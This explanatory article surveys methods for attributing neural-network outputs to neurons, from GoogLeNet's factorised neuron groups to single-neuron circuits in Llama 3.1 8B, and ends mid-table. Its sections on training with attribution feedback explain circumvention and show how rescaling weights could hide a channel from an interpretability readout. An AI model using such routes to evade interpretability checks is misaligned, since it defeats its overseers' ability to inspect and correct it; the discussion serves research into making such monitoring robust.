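# Attributing a neural network's outputs to its neurons, and using the attributions to supervise training

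## What it means to attribute an output to neurons

Attribution means dividing the credit for a neural network's output among the parts of the network that produced it. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. An attribution method scores each of these numbers, or each group of them, by how much it contributed to a given output. Researchers first developed much of the mathematics for scoring inputs, such as the pixels that led an image classifier to its label. In 2018 they applied it to the units inside the network, and by 2026 they were using it on language models with billions of weights.

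Attribution is of practical interest because developers design only the training process, which then finds the weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. A supervisor who has only the outputs cannot tell a model that answers well for a good reason from one that answers well for a bad reason, at least until the two give different answers on some new input. A score computed from the internals might distinguish them sooner. But the score might also become inaccurate once training starts to optimize for it, and much of the recent work addresses this risk.

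### Layers, neurons and logits

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron. Image networks often apply the same weights at every position in the picture, and researchers then tend to treat all the neurons that share those weights as one unit, called a "filter".

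Language models mostly use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It takes text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every transformer layer adds to that vector twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block, works on each token's vector separately. Inside the MLP block, a weight matrix turns the vector into a list of hidden values, a non-linear function acts on each value, and each resulting activation n scales a fixed output vector w of its own. The block adds the total to the residual stream:

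MLP output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "neuron" only for these hidden values after the non-linear function. There is reason to single them out, because the function makes individual neurons more likely to represent something, though it doesn't guarantee that they do. Without it, one could rotate the hidden coordinates and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no coordinate would be more likely to be meaningful than any other. The function prevents this by acting on each coordinate separately, which gives the layer what interpretability researchers call a privileged basis.

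After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. An attribution explains a single number, often the difference between two logits. After the words "The parents", for example, researchers might take the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the difference measures the model's preference for the plural verb.

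### When one neuron stands for several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues give this as one reason why networks do not divide neatly into their architectural components. It also makes attributions harder to interpret. If a neuron responds to both legal Latin and baseball scores, a high attribution score for it does not show which of the two mattered.

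One remedy is to change the units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. It encodes an activation vector x as a longer list of numbers,

features = g(W(x − b) + c),

where W, b and c are learned and g is again a non-linear function. Most entries in the list are zero for any given input, and the SAE learns to rebuild x from the few that are not. Each entry is an SAE feature, and the hope is that each stands for one concept. When Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features, they used SAEs with eight times as many features as the vectors had coordinates.

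However, the rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, and the leftover error has no interpretation. Features can also split or absorb one another, which brings polysemanticity back in another form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes a trade-off in which neurons are built into the architecture but may be polysemantic, while features may be more meaningful but depend on how the interpreter learned them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reported that explanations made of SAE features are more concise than those made of neurons, but Arora and colleagues dispute this.

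### Three ways to score a neuron

We write h for the activations of a layer, hᵢ for the activation of one neuron in it, and f(h) for the output score that the rest of the network computes from h. Saying that a neuron contributed to the output means comparing what happened with what would have happened if its activation had been different. Every method therefore needs a baseline b, which supplies the alternative activations.

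The most direct score comes from ablation. Replace the neuron's activation with its baseline value, run the rest of the network again, and record the drop:

ablation score = f(h) − f(h with hᵢ set to bᵢ)

Zero is the simplest replacement. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found it noisy in practice and pointed out that zero is arbitrary, since later parts of the network may depend on the average activation as a constant. The paper instead used the average over a set of reference inputs. A third option is to use the activation from one contrasting input, such as "The parent" for "The parents".

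Ablation measures an actual effect on the network itself, but it takes a separate run for each neuron. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of n units would take 2ⁿ runs, one for every subset, or about 10³⁰ runs for a hundred neurons.

Activation times gradient avoids the cost. The gradient ∂f/∂hᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to the neuron, that is, how fast the output changes if the activation moves a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network yields the slopes of all neurons at once, and the score is

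activation × gradient = hᵢ × ∂f/∂hᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the activation hᵢ estimates the zero-ablation score, assuming the slope stays constant down to zero. For another baseline bᵢ, the multiplier is hᵢ − bᵢ. The estimate is exact for a linear function but can be badly wrong for a nonlinear one. Suppose a neuron with activation x feeds a ReLU with a threshold at 10. When x is slightly above 10, the output is barely positive, so setting x to zero would barely change it. But the slope there is 1, so the estimated score is slightly above 10.

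Integrated Gradients replaces the one slope with an average of slopes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it for inputs. Applied to a layer of neurons, it moves all the activations together in a straight line from b to h, takes the slope at every point on the way, and averages:

IGᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hᵢ (b + α(h − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activations. In practice one adds up slopes at a finite number of points; Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300.

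### A worked example

The differences show up in a network with only two neurons. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a small diagram of one that comes down to a single formula:

f = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

The output rises with the sum of the two activations until it reaches 1 and then stays there. If both activations are 1 and both baseline values are 0, the output is min(1, 2) = 1, compared with 0 at the baseline, so the change to explain is 1.

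At the actual activations the sum is 2, and the function is flat above 1. The gradient is therefore 0 for both neurons, and activation times gradient attributes 1 × 0 = 0 to each. Ablating either neuron alone leaves the output unchanged at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, but ablating both reduces it to min(1, 0) = 0.

For Integrated Gradients, h₁ = h₂ = α along the line, with α going from 0 to 1, so the output is min(1, 2α). The output's slope with respect to either neuron is 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 after that. The integral of the slope is therefore 0.5, and each neuron's score is (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5.

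| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ablation of both together | – | – | 1 |

For real networks, the integral has to be approximated numerically, which adds error. For example, using ten evenly spaced points on this line gives each neuron an attribution of 0.4 or 0.5, depending on which slope the software assigns at the kink.

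The scores from Integrated Gradients add up to exactly the change in the output. This property, called conservation, holds for any baseline and any network whose output is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. (Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness, but people who study circuits use that word for something else.) It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the difference in output between its ends. The scores from activation times gradient don't have to add up to the change in the output, and in the example they add up to 0 when the output changes by 1.

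Conservation guarantees that the attributions add up to the right total, but not that each share is right. If the path had raised h₁ from 0 to 1 first and h₂ afterwards, h₁ would have received the whole 1 and h₂ nothing, and the total would still have been correct. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike, which is a good argument for it. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the axioms behind such methods, points out that every proof of this sort fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues also give an example where another reasonable method produces a different answer. For min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a zero baseline, their method gives x₁ all the credit, while averaging over both orders of switching the variables on gives each variable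 half. They call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

The baseline matters as much as the path. If we instead measure the example against a baseline of h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0, perhaps because the contrasting input also activates h₁, the output is 1 at both the baseline and the example. There is then no change in output to attribute, so every score is 0.

Attribution to hidden neurons also depends on whether the straight line runs between two inputs or between the hidden activations they produce. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extended Integrated Gradients to hidden neurons under the name conductance. It uses the straight line between inputs, so the hidden activations follow whatever curve the network produces. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) then showed that conductance equals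 integrating gradients along that curve in the hidden layer. Suppose that, as the input moves from baseline to actual value, h₁ rises to 1 in the first half of the path and h₂ rises to 1 in the second. Conductance gives h₁ a score of 1 and h₂ a score of 0, although both end at 1 and the output depends on them in the same way. Conservation holds for both the curve and the straight line between hidden activations.

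### Why redundancy makes groups matter

In the example, each neuron is a backup for the other. Testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the pair does. Trained networks also contain backups. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found attention heads (the units of an attention block) that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that do this only after the regular ones are ablated.

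This makes single ablations an awkward test of attribution methods, though they are the obvious one. Dhamdhere and colleagues used this test on an image classifier, with 100 photographs and the ten highest-scoring filters for each. The effect of ablating a filter had a correlation of 0.07 with its raw activation, 0.79 with its conductance and 0.92 with its activation times gradient. They discount the 0.92 because removing filters one by one is close to computing a gradient in one big step. The toy example supports them, since single ablation and activation times gradient agree perfectly there and both miss what the pair does.

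A group score is therefore a different measurement from a neuron score. The easy way to compute one is to add up the scores of the group's members, as Dhamdhere and colleagues do for all the neurons in a filter. Conservation guarantees that the sum over a whole layer equals the effect of setting that layer to its baseline, but this guarantee doesn't extend to part of a layer. For example, h₁ has a score of 0.5 even though ablating it doesn't change the output.

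Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje tested how closely summed scores match the effect of ablating a group of neurons. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they ablated the tenth of a layer's neurons that were furthest from their baseline values, then compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer they tried, Integrated Gradients was off by 255.5 on average, the plain gradient method by 255.3, and DeepLIFT, which backpropagates finite differences instead of gradients, by 145.7. Conservation therefore gave Integrated Gradients no advantage over the plain gradient method on this task, though the researchers warn against expecting the same elsewhere. Measuring what a group does requires ablating the group. Choosing which neurons to group is a separate problem, and one early method used matrix factorisation to group neurons that tend to be active together.

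### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

A circuit is a small set of units and connections thought to produce some behaviour. Researchers usually propose one by ranking units by attribution score and keeping the highest-ranked. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises treating the result as a hypothesis, because a slope-based score describes the network only near one input. Two measurements then test the hypothesis.

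Let m(S) be the output score, averaged over many inputs, when the units in S run normally and all other units sit at their baseline values. Let m(all) be the score of the intact model and m(none) the score with everything ablated. In the form that Arora, Wu and colleagues use,

faithfulness of C = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

circuit completeness of C = [m(all except C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

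Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour the circuit produces by itself, and the ideal is 1. Circuit completeness is how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit, and the ideal is 0, so a lower score means a more complete circuit. Recent work uses both scores to decide when to stop searching for a circuit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for instance, adds neurons to a circuit for predicting the word "eat" until both scores are good enough.

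In the example, a circuit containing only h₁ has a perfect faithfulness of 1, because the output is still 1 when h₂ is set to zero. Its circuit completeness is also 1, the worst value, because the output is still 1 when h₁ is removed and h₂ is kept. The circuit {h₁, h₂} has the same faithfulness but a circuit completeness of 0, so faithfulness alone can't be used to distinguish the partial explanation from the full one.

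Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalise this by classifying each place where several units feed into another unit as a type of logic gate. The example behaves like an OR gate, where either input is enough. A circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to be faithful, but all of them to be complete. An AND gate requires every input, so a circuit needs all of them to be faithful and only one to be complete. In GPT-2 small, they found that removing one connection of an OR gate changed the output very little, and that the connections into an OR gate almost always came from units with the same function. Standard search methods, which remove pieces and check for damage, recover OR gates only in part or not at all. A supervisor who disables a faithful but incomplete circuit may therefore find that the missing parts still produce the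 behaviour.

Both numbers also depend on the ablation method. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists the standard objections to replacing activations with their averages. The replacement can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, it can change performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may need. The researchers still use averages, because swapping in activations from another input made good scores easier to get but produced circuits that they found unsatisfying.

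### A concept that is present and a concept that is used

A probe answers a different question from an attribution. It is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. A researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, records the activations of some layer on each, and fits a simple model to tell them apart, typically

probability that the concept is present = σ(v·h + c)

where v is a list of weights, one per neuron, c is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new inputs, the layer carries information about the concept. Whether the network does anything with that information is left open. Sharkey and colleagues list it as an open problem that probes pick up correlations and not causal variables.

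A layer can encode a concept that the output does not use. Suppose the example has a third neuron, h₃, which is 1 when a photograph was taken outdoors and 0 otherwise, and the output is still min(1, h₁ + h₂). A probe on this layer detects outdoor photographs without error, but ablating h₃ does not change the output. The slope with respect to h₃ is zero everywhere, and Integrated Gradients gives it an attribution of 0, as it must for any variable the function does not depend on. The presence of a concept in a model's activations or output is usually called expression, and the output's dependence on the concept is usually called reliance.

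Attribution, by contrast, can show that the output depends on a neuron without showing what the neuron represents. Concluding that redness mattered because neuron 76 mattered requires further evidence about what activates neuron 76. A neuron can also score zero even though the model uses it. Activation times gradient gave 0 to h₁ and h₂, which together produced the entire output. Showing that a model does or does not rely on a concept requires both locating the concept and intervening on everything that carries it.

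### Inspecting, watching and training

People put such readings to use in three ways, which ask very different things of the method.

The oldest use of attributions is to inspect a finished model. The weights are fixed, the analyst can try several methods and baselines, and an inaccurate score misleads the analyst without changing the model. These are ordinary measurement errors, and ablation can catch many of them.

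A developer can also compute scores during training, on saved copies of the model called checkpoints, without acting on them. Arora, Wu and colleagues list this as a possible use of circuits and as part of their case for neurons. Every checkpoint already has neurons, whereas learned features are hard to carry through a training run without extra computation. A neuron may come to respond to something else as the weights change, so its function can change even if its score stays the same. But as long as nobody acts on the scores, training does not reward distorting them. This is less true once a developer discards checkpoints with bad scores, because the remaining models are then partly the ones that happened to score well.

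Training on the scores is the most ambitious use. The developer adds the reading to the quantity that training minimises, for example

loss = task loss + λ × (size of the attribution score)

where λ sets how much the score counts. Reliance penalties, which discourage an image classifier from using the background, have this general shape. Now every weight in the network moves in whatever direction lowers the score, and there can be more than one such direction. Suppose h₁ = h₂ = 0.4 in the example. The output is 0.8, the slope is 1, and activation times gradient gives each neuron 0.4. Training could lower those scores by shrinking the activations, which is what the developer wants. It could equally raise both activations to 1. The slope then vanishes, both scores fall to 0, and the two neurons drive the output harder than before. Integrated Gradients would not miss this particular move, since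 its scores go up from 0.4 to 0.5. It would miss the same information travelling through a neuron that the penalty does not cover. Changes of this kind, which leave a penalised concept in use or in place but outside the original reading, go by the name of circumvention. Whether a concept can still be read from the model after such training is its monitorability. The arithmetic establishes only that circumvention is possible. How often real training takes that route, and with which readings, is a matter for experiment.

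## Neuron groups in an image classifier, 2018

In March 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, mostly at Google) proposed training networks on readings of their internals, though the article was otherwise about user interfaces. It combined techniques that researchers had studied separately into interactive diagrams of how an image classifier reaches a decision. One diagram relied on a method that sorted a layer's neurons into a handful of groups and scored each group.

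The classifier was GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It takes a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, passes it through 22 layers and gives a score to each of 1,000 classes, such as "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Olah and colleagues picked it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they said they did not know why.

### Too many neurons to read

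GoogLeNet runs the same detectors at every position in the image, so a layer's activations form a three-dimensional block, which the article calls a cube. Two axes give the position and the third gives the detector, or channel (called a filter in the previous section). The layer mixed4d has 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels, which makes 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 neurons.

The researchers gave these neurons some meaning by attaching a picture to each one. They made the pictures with feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the chosen neuron responds strongly. In the announcement of the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) contrast the useless reading "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with "the floppy ear detector fired". The researchers kept the pictures even for neurons that could be described in words, because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors,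 which seem to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to.

Nobody can look through 100,000 pictures to understand one decision. Adding up the attributions over channels or over positions gives fewer numbers to examine, but either way loses important information. Adding up over channels leaves 196 totals, one per position, which show where in the photograph the evidence for "Labrador retriever" came from, but not whether it was an ear or a snout. Adding up over positions leaves 528 totals, one per channel, which show that the floppy-ear detector helped but not where it responded. Even with only 528 totals, Olah and colleagues estimate that it would take hours to go through the long tail of channels with slight effects.

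### Grouping by matrix factorisation

Many channels and positions are active together, so one can treat them as a unit. The researchers found such units with non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique for approximating a large table of numbers as the product of two much smaller ones. For mixed4d and six groups it goes like this:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the cube. Flatten it into a matrix A with one row per position and one column per channel, so 196 rows by 528 columns.
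2. Find two matrices without negative entries, W (196 by 6) and H (6 by 528), that make the product WH as close as possible to A. "Close" means that the sum of the squared differences between their entries is small. Software such as scikit-learn, a Python library, searches for them numerically.
3. Treat each of the six factors as a group. Column k of W gives the strength of group k at each position, and row k of H gives the mix of channels that belongs to it. Multiplying the two gives the group's share of every activation in the layer.
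4. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every activation in A. Multiply each of the group's shares by the matching gradient, and add up the results.

Written out, with p for position and c for channel,

score of group k = Σ W_pk × H_kc × ∂(class logit)/∂A_pc, summed over all p and c

This is the dot product of the group's activations with the gradient. It is the activation × gradient method of the previous section, applied to a group instead of a single neuron.

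The constraint against negative numbers suits GoogLeNet, since its ReLUs never output any. It also means that groups can only add to one another. Without it, one group could contain a large amount of "fur" that another subtracts, and neither would correspond to anything in the picture. The researchers acknowledge that the constraint makes the reconstruction less efficient. They kept it because, in their experience, the resulting groups seem more independent and meaningful, though they did not measure this.

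A small case can be checked by hand. Take three positions and three channels, with these activations:

| Position | Ear | Fur | Whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Two groups reproduce the table exactly. The first has position weights (2, 1, 0) and channel weights (4, 1, 0), so it is strongest on the left and consists mostly of ear. The second has position weights (0, 1, 2) and channel weights (0, 1, 3), so it is strongest on the right and consists mostly of whiskers. At the middle position both groups have weight 1, which gives (4, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (4, 2, 3), as in the table. The fur channel has the same activation everywhere, so it would not distinguish the two animals by itself, and the factorisation splits it between the two groups.

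Suppose the gradient of the "Labrador" logit is 0.5 for ear, 0.1 for fur and −0.2 for whiskers at every position. The first group's activations add up to 12 for ear and 3 for fur, so its score is 12 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 6.3. The second group's add up to 3 for fur and 9 for whiskers, so its score is 3 × 0.1 − 9 × 0.2 = −1.5. The two scores add up to 4.8, which is also the sum of the nine neurons' separate scores.

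### Six groups in one photograph

The code published with the article does the same for mixed4d and a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. It numbers the six groups from left to right and scores each group for two classes. The last column gives the difference between the two scores, which estimates how much more each group contributed to the dog class than to the cat class.

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
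|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

Groups 1 and 2 provide most of the evidence for the dog, and groups 5 and 6 most of the evidence for the cat. Whether group 3 favours the dog depends on the choice of output. It lowers the Labrador's logit, but it lowers the cat's by even more, so it favours the dog when the two are compared.

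This summary is very compact. W and H together hold 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488, and the viewer sees six coloured regions, each with a picture of what the group responds to. However, the scores are estimates from slopes at a single point, so they have all the weaknesses that the min(1, h₁ + h₂) example exposed. Any part of A that WH does not reproduce belongs to no group and gets no score. The researchers also did not ablate any groups to check whether the network's answer changed as predicted.

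### What to factorise, and over how many images

Olah and colleagues say that reusing one image's groups on another would not be effective, and that each image needs its own factorisation. This works for understanding a single decision but is awkward for supervision. "Group 2" in one photograph has no fixed counterpart in the next, or in the next checkpoint of the same network, so nobody can follow a group over time without first working out which groups correspond. The researchers mention this alignment problem as one of the challenges in comparing models.

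They also point out that quantities other than activations can be factorised, depending on the purpose. Groups made from activations describe what the network detected, those made from gradients describe what would change its behaviour, and those made from attributions describe what caused its present behaviour. In the small example, fur makes up six of the 27 units of activation but contributes only 0.6 to the Labrador score, so factorising attributions would give it much less weight. But gradients and attributions can be negative, and the standard algorithm does not accept negative numbers. They say only that there are ways around this, and the published diagrams use activations.

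In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata, Olah and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. They factorised attributions from a few thousand frames at once, so that the same groups applied throughout the game. To deal with negative attributions, they separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them. With only a few groups, those based on attributions usually picked out more important objects than those based on activations, because attributions take into account whether a neuron's response matters. Most of the groups consisted almost entirely of one channel, so here the method was largely a way of selecting channels.

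This time the researchers tested the groups by editing the weights of the following layer to remove the direction that represented buzzsaws, then running the game on 10,000 levels. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while the network avoided other hazards as well as before. This is strong evidence that the group's label was correct. But when the researchers left the weights unchanged and made the buzzsaws invisible, the network lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited network was still detecting many buzzsaws by some other route. Repeated edits never removed more than about half of the network's ability to avoid buzzsaws without damaging other abilities. In the terms of the previous section, the group was a real part of the circuit but far from a complete one.

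### Whether the pictures and scores are accurate

Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative and raise two doubts about them. One is whether a neuron means the same thing in different images and whether its picture shows that meaning correctly. The labels in every diagram depend on both. In reply, they cite their earlier study of GoogLeNet, which examined the range of photographs that activate a neuron and generated deliberately varied pictures for it. Many neurons passed these checks. Others were polysemantic, such as one that responded to both cats and cars. For these, the researchers suggest showing several pictures per neuron or changing the units to separate their meanings. They add that an imperfect detector can still be useful.

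The reply is reasonable for GoogLeNet, but they had chosen GoogLeNet for its meaningful neurons. In the CoinRun network, feature visualisation produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer, so Hilton and colleagues had to use patches of real game frames instead. The training data also affected how meaningful the units were. Two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels of the game, and between 70% and 96% in those trained on 100,000. The researchers say the ratings were subjective, but the gap is large.

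Later work on the feature visualisations themselves is more damaging. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network processes normal images. Someone has to build such a network on purpose, but they also found that ordinary networks process these visualisations very differently from natural images. A picture that strongly activates a neuron may therefore be poor evidence of how the neuron responds to a photograph of a dog.

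Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable, and that the whole idea of attribution might be flawed. If an output results from several inputs interacting, the credit each one gets can depend on the order in which one switches them on, as it did for h₁ and h₂ in the previous section. They answer that the mapping between adjacent layers is essentially linear, so the problem barely arises there. For more distant layers, they say that in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution to the input, and they do not believe the order matters enough to dominate the result.

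The first answer is sound but doesn't cover the puppy and kitten example. According to Szegedy and colleagues' description of the network, six convolutional layers with ReLUs lie between mixed4d and the final linear layer that computes the class scores. Only the second answer covers that distance, and it is a report of experience without figures. When attributing to positions, the researchers also altered the gradient of GoogLeNet's pooling layers, because the true gradient produced noise and checkerboard patterns.

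*Understanding RL Vision* reports a problem unrelated to the order of switching, which is that attributions in the CoinRun network sometimes had the wrong sign, making a buzzsaw seem to improve the chance of success. The researchers' best guess is that correlated objects cause this. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If reaching the end should raise the prediction by 2%, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The predictions are about the same, but in the second case an accurate attribution would show walls as lowering the prediction.

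### Feedback on the decision process

The training proposal, a single paragraph near the end of the article, starts from a weakness of human feedback. In this method, people judge a model's outputs and training favours the ones they approve of, so it works only if the fault is visible in the outputs they see. Olah and colleagues give two examples of faults that may not be visible. A model can discriminate so subtly that a reviewer cannot point to it, or it can make decisions in a way that would have bad consequences in situations that never come up in training.

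"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" suggests that people should also give feedback on how the model reached its decision, which they would see through the interfaces. A reviewer might notice that a group of neurons representing grass had raised the Labrador score, and mark the decision down even though the answer was correct. The aim is a model that makes the right decisions "for the right reasons". The paper notes that nearly all of its techniques are differentiable. Training could therefore work out how each weight affects the attributions and adjust the weights accordingly, just as it does for ordinary errors.

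The article demonstrates interfaces but does not test this proposal by training a network with such feedback. It also does not specify a training objective.

The researchers warn that training of this kind optimises the model to look right in the interface, and that if developers are careless, "this may lead to the model fooling us". When discussing trust, they add that training on interpretability feedback puts the techniques in an adversarial setting.

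They don't describe how the fooling would work, but their own grouping algorithm makes it possible. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.2, so its attribution is 2. Dividing all the weights and the constant that feed into the channel by 100, and multiplying all the weights that lead out of it by 100, leaves the network's outputs exactly the same, because dividing a ReLU's input by 100 also divides its output by 100. The activation is now 0.1 and the gradient is 20, so the attribution is still 2. But the algorithm factorises the activations into groups that approximately reproduce them, and leaving this channel out now adds only 0.01 to the squared error instead of 100. With just six groups for the whole layer, the channel will probably disappear from all of them, even though it affects the output as much as before. Factorising attributions instead would avoid this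 failure, though attributions can fail in other ways.

The idea came up again in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a summary by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that Olah called pretty accurate in the comments. Hubinger compares feedback on process to asking students to show their work. He repeats the warning that a model might only look transparent, and weighs it against the benefit of steering training away from models that nobody can interpret. Wei Dai objected in the comments that the approach would be inefficient. Correcting a network's reasoning bit by bit seemed to him like "programming by nudging", in which someone starts from random code and changes it a little at a time until it works. He wondered whether Olah was assuming future methods that would learn from far less feedback.

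Hubinger lists the uses of interpretability in Olah's order of importance. Auditing models before release comes first, followed by designing models with a better understanding of why they work, and then giving feedback on process during training. A developer who finds a fault in an audit can discard the model and try again. Hubinger adds that even auditing relies on the model not actively trying to deceive the tools.

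## Tracing a language model's answer through single neurons, 2026

Many of GoogLeNet's neurons responded to something recognisable, such as a floppy ear. But by the mid-2020s, most researchers who traced computations inside language models believed that each concept was spread over many neurons and that each neuron took part in many concepts. They expected a circuit of neurons to be too large to understand, so they trained SAEs or similar auxiliary networks and built their circuits from the learned features.

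This belief had experimental support. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. An earlier study, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had found much the same.

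In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and at Stanford University dispute this belief. "Sparse" means that a few units are enough. They argue that neurons had done badly in such comparisons because researchers had counted the wrong numbers as neurons and had scored them with Integrated Gradients, which gives noisy results in deep networks.

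### Which numbers count as neurons

Most of the experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights. Each of its 32 MLP blocks turns a token's vector of 4,096 numbers into 14,336 hidden activations. A last matrix, the down-projection, turns these back into 4,096 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations as their neurons. They say earlier circuit studies had used coordinates of the block's output instead.

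For example, suppose a block has two hidden neurons and two output coordinates. The first neuron has an activation of 5 and the output vector (0.6, 0.8), and the second is inactive, so the block's output is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Describing this output takes one unit in a circuit of hidden activations and two in a circuit of output coordinates. In Llama, one active neuron can affect all 4,096 coordinates.

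The axes of the output are also arbitrary. We could rotate them so that the first axis points along (0.6, 0.8), and adjust every matrix that writes to or reads from the residual stream to match. The model would behave exactly as before, but the output would now be (5, 0), and one coordinate would be enough to describe it. The size of a circuit of output coordinates therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. The non-linear function rules out such a rotation for the hidden activations, so they form a privileged basis, unlike the outputs.

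Arora and colleagues offer this difference only as a hypothesis about why hidden activations work better. The distribution of attribution scores fits the hypothesis. A few hidden activations scored much higher than the rest, so keeping only the top-ranked ones lost less than it did with output coordinates. The high-scoring activations were also spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, whereas the high-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two.

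### Scoring every neuron with one backward pass

RelP, short for relevance patching, first makes a curved function linear, so it needs only one slope instead of the many that Integrated Gradients averages. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derived it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that pass the output score backwards through the network and divide it among the inputs of each layer. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons.

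The curvature in Llama comes from a few known places. One of them is the MLP block, where each hidden activation is a product,

h = z × σ(z) × u

Here z and u are two different weighted sums of the block's input, and σ squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1, so that σ(z) works like a gate that can be more or less open. RelP handles this and the other curved parts as follows:

1. Run the model on the text as usual and record everything it computes.
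2. Freeze the normalisation term. Llama divides the residual stream by its overall size before each block reads from it. Treat that divisor as a constant with the value it had on this text.
3. Freeze the gate σ(z) in every MLP neuron in the same way.
4. Freeze the attention pattern, which is the set of weights that determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one.
5. Compute the gradient of the output score with one backward pass, and halve it wherever it passes through a product of z and u.
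6. Multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient.

Written out, with m for the output score and a hat for the frozen version of the model,

RelP score of neuron i = hᵢ × ∂m̂/∂hᵢ

When the baseline is a contrasting input, the multiplier is again the difference between the two activations. The frozen version gives the same output as the real model on this text and differs only in its slopes. Arora and colleagues run all their ablation tests on the real model.

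An example with one hidden neuron shows what the freezing and halving do. The neuron's z is the activation a of an earlier neuron, and its u is the activation b of another. If a = 2 and b = 1, the neuron's activation is 2 × σ(2) × 1 ≈ 2 × 0.88 × 1 = 1.76. With zero as the baseline, the task is to divide this 1.76 between a and b.

| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 2.18 | 1.76 | 3.94 |
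| The same with the gate frozen | 1.76 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| RelP (gate frozen, gradient halved) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
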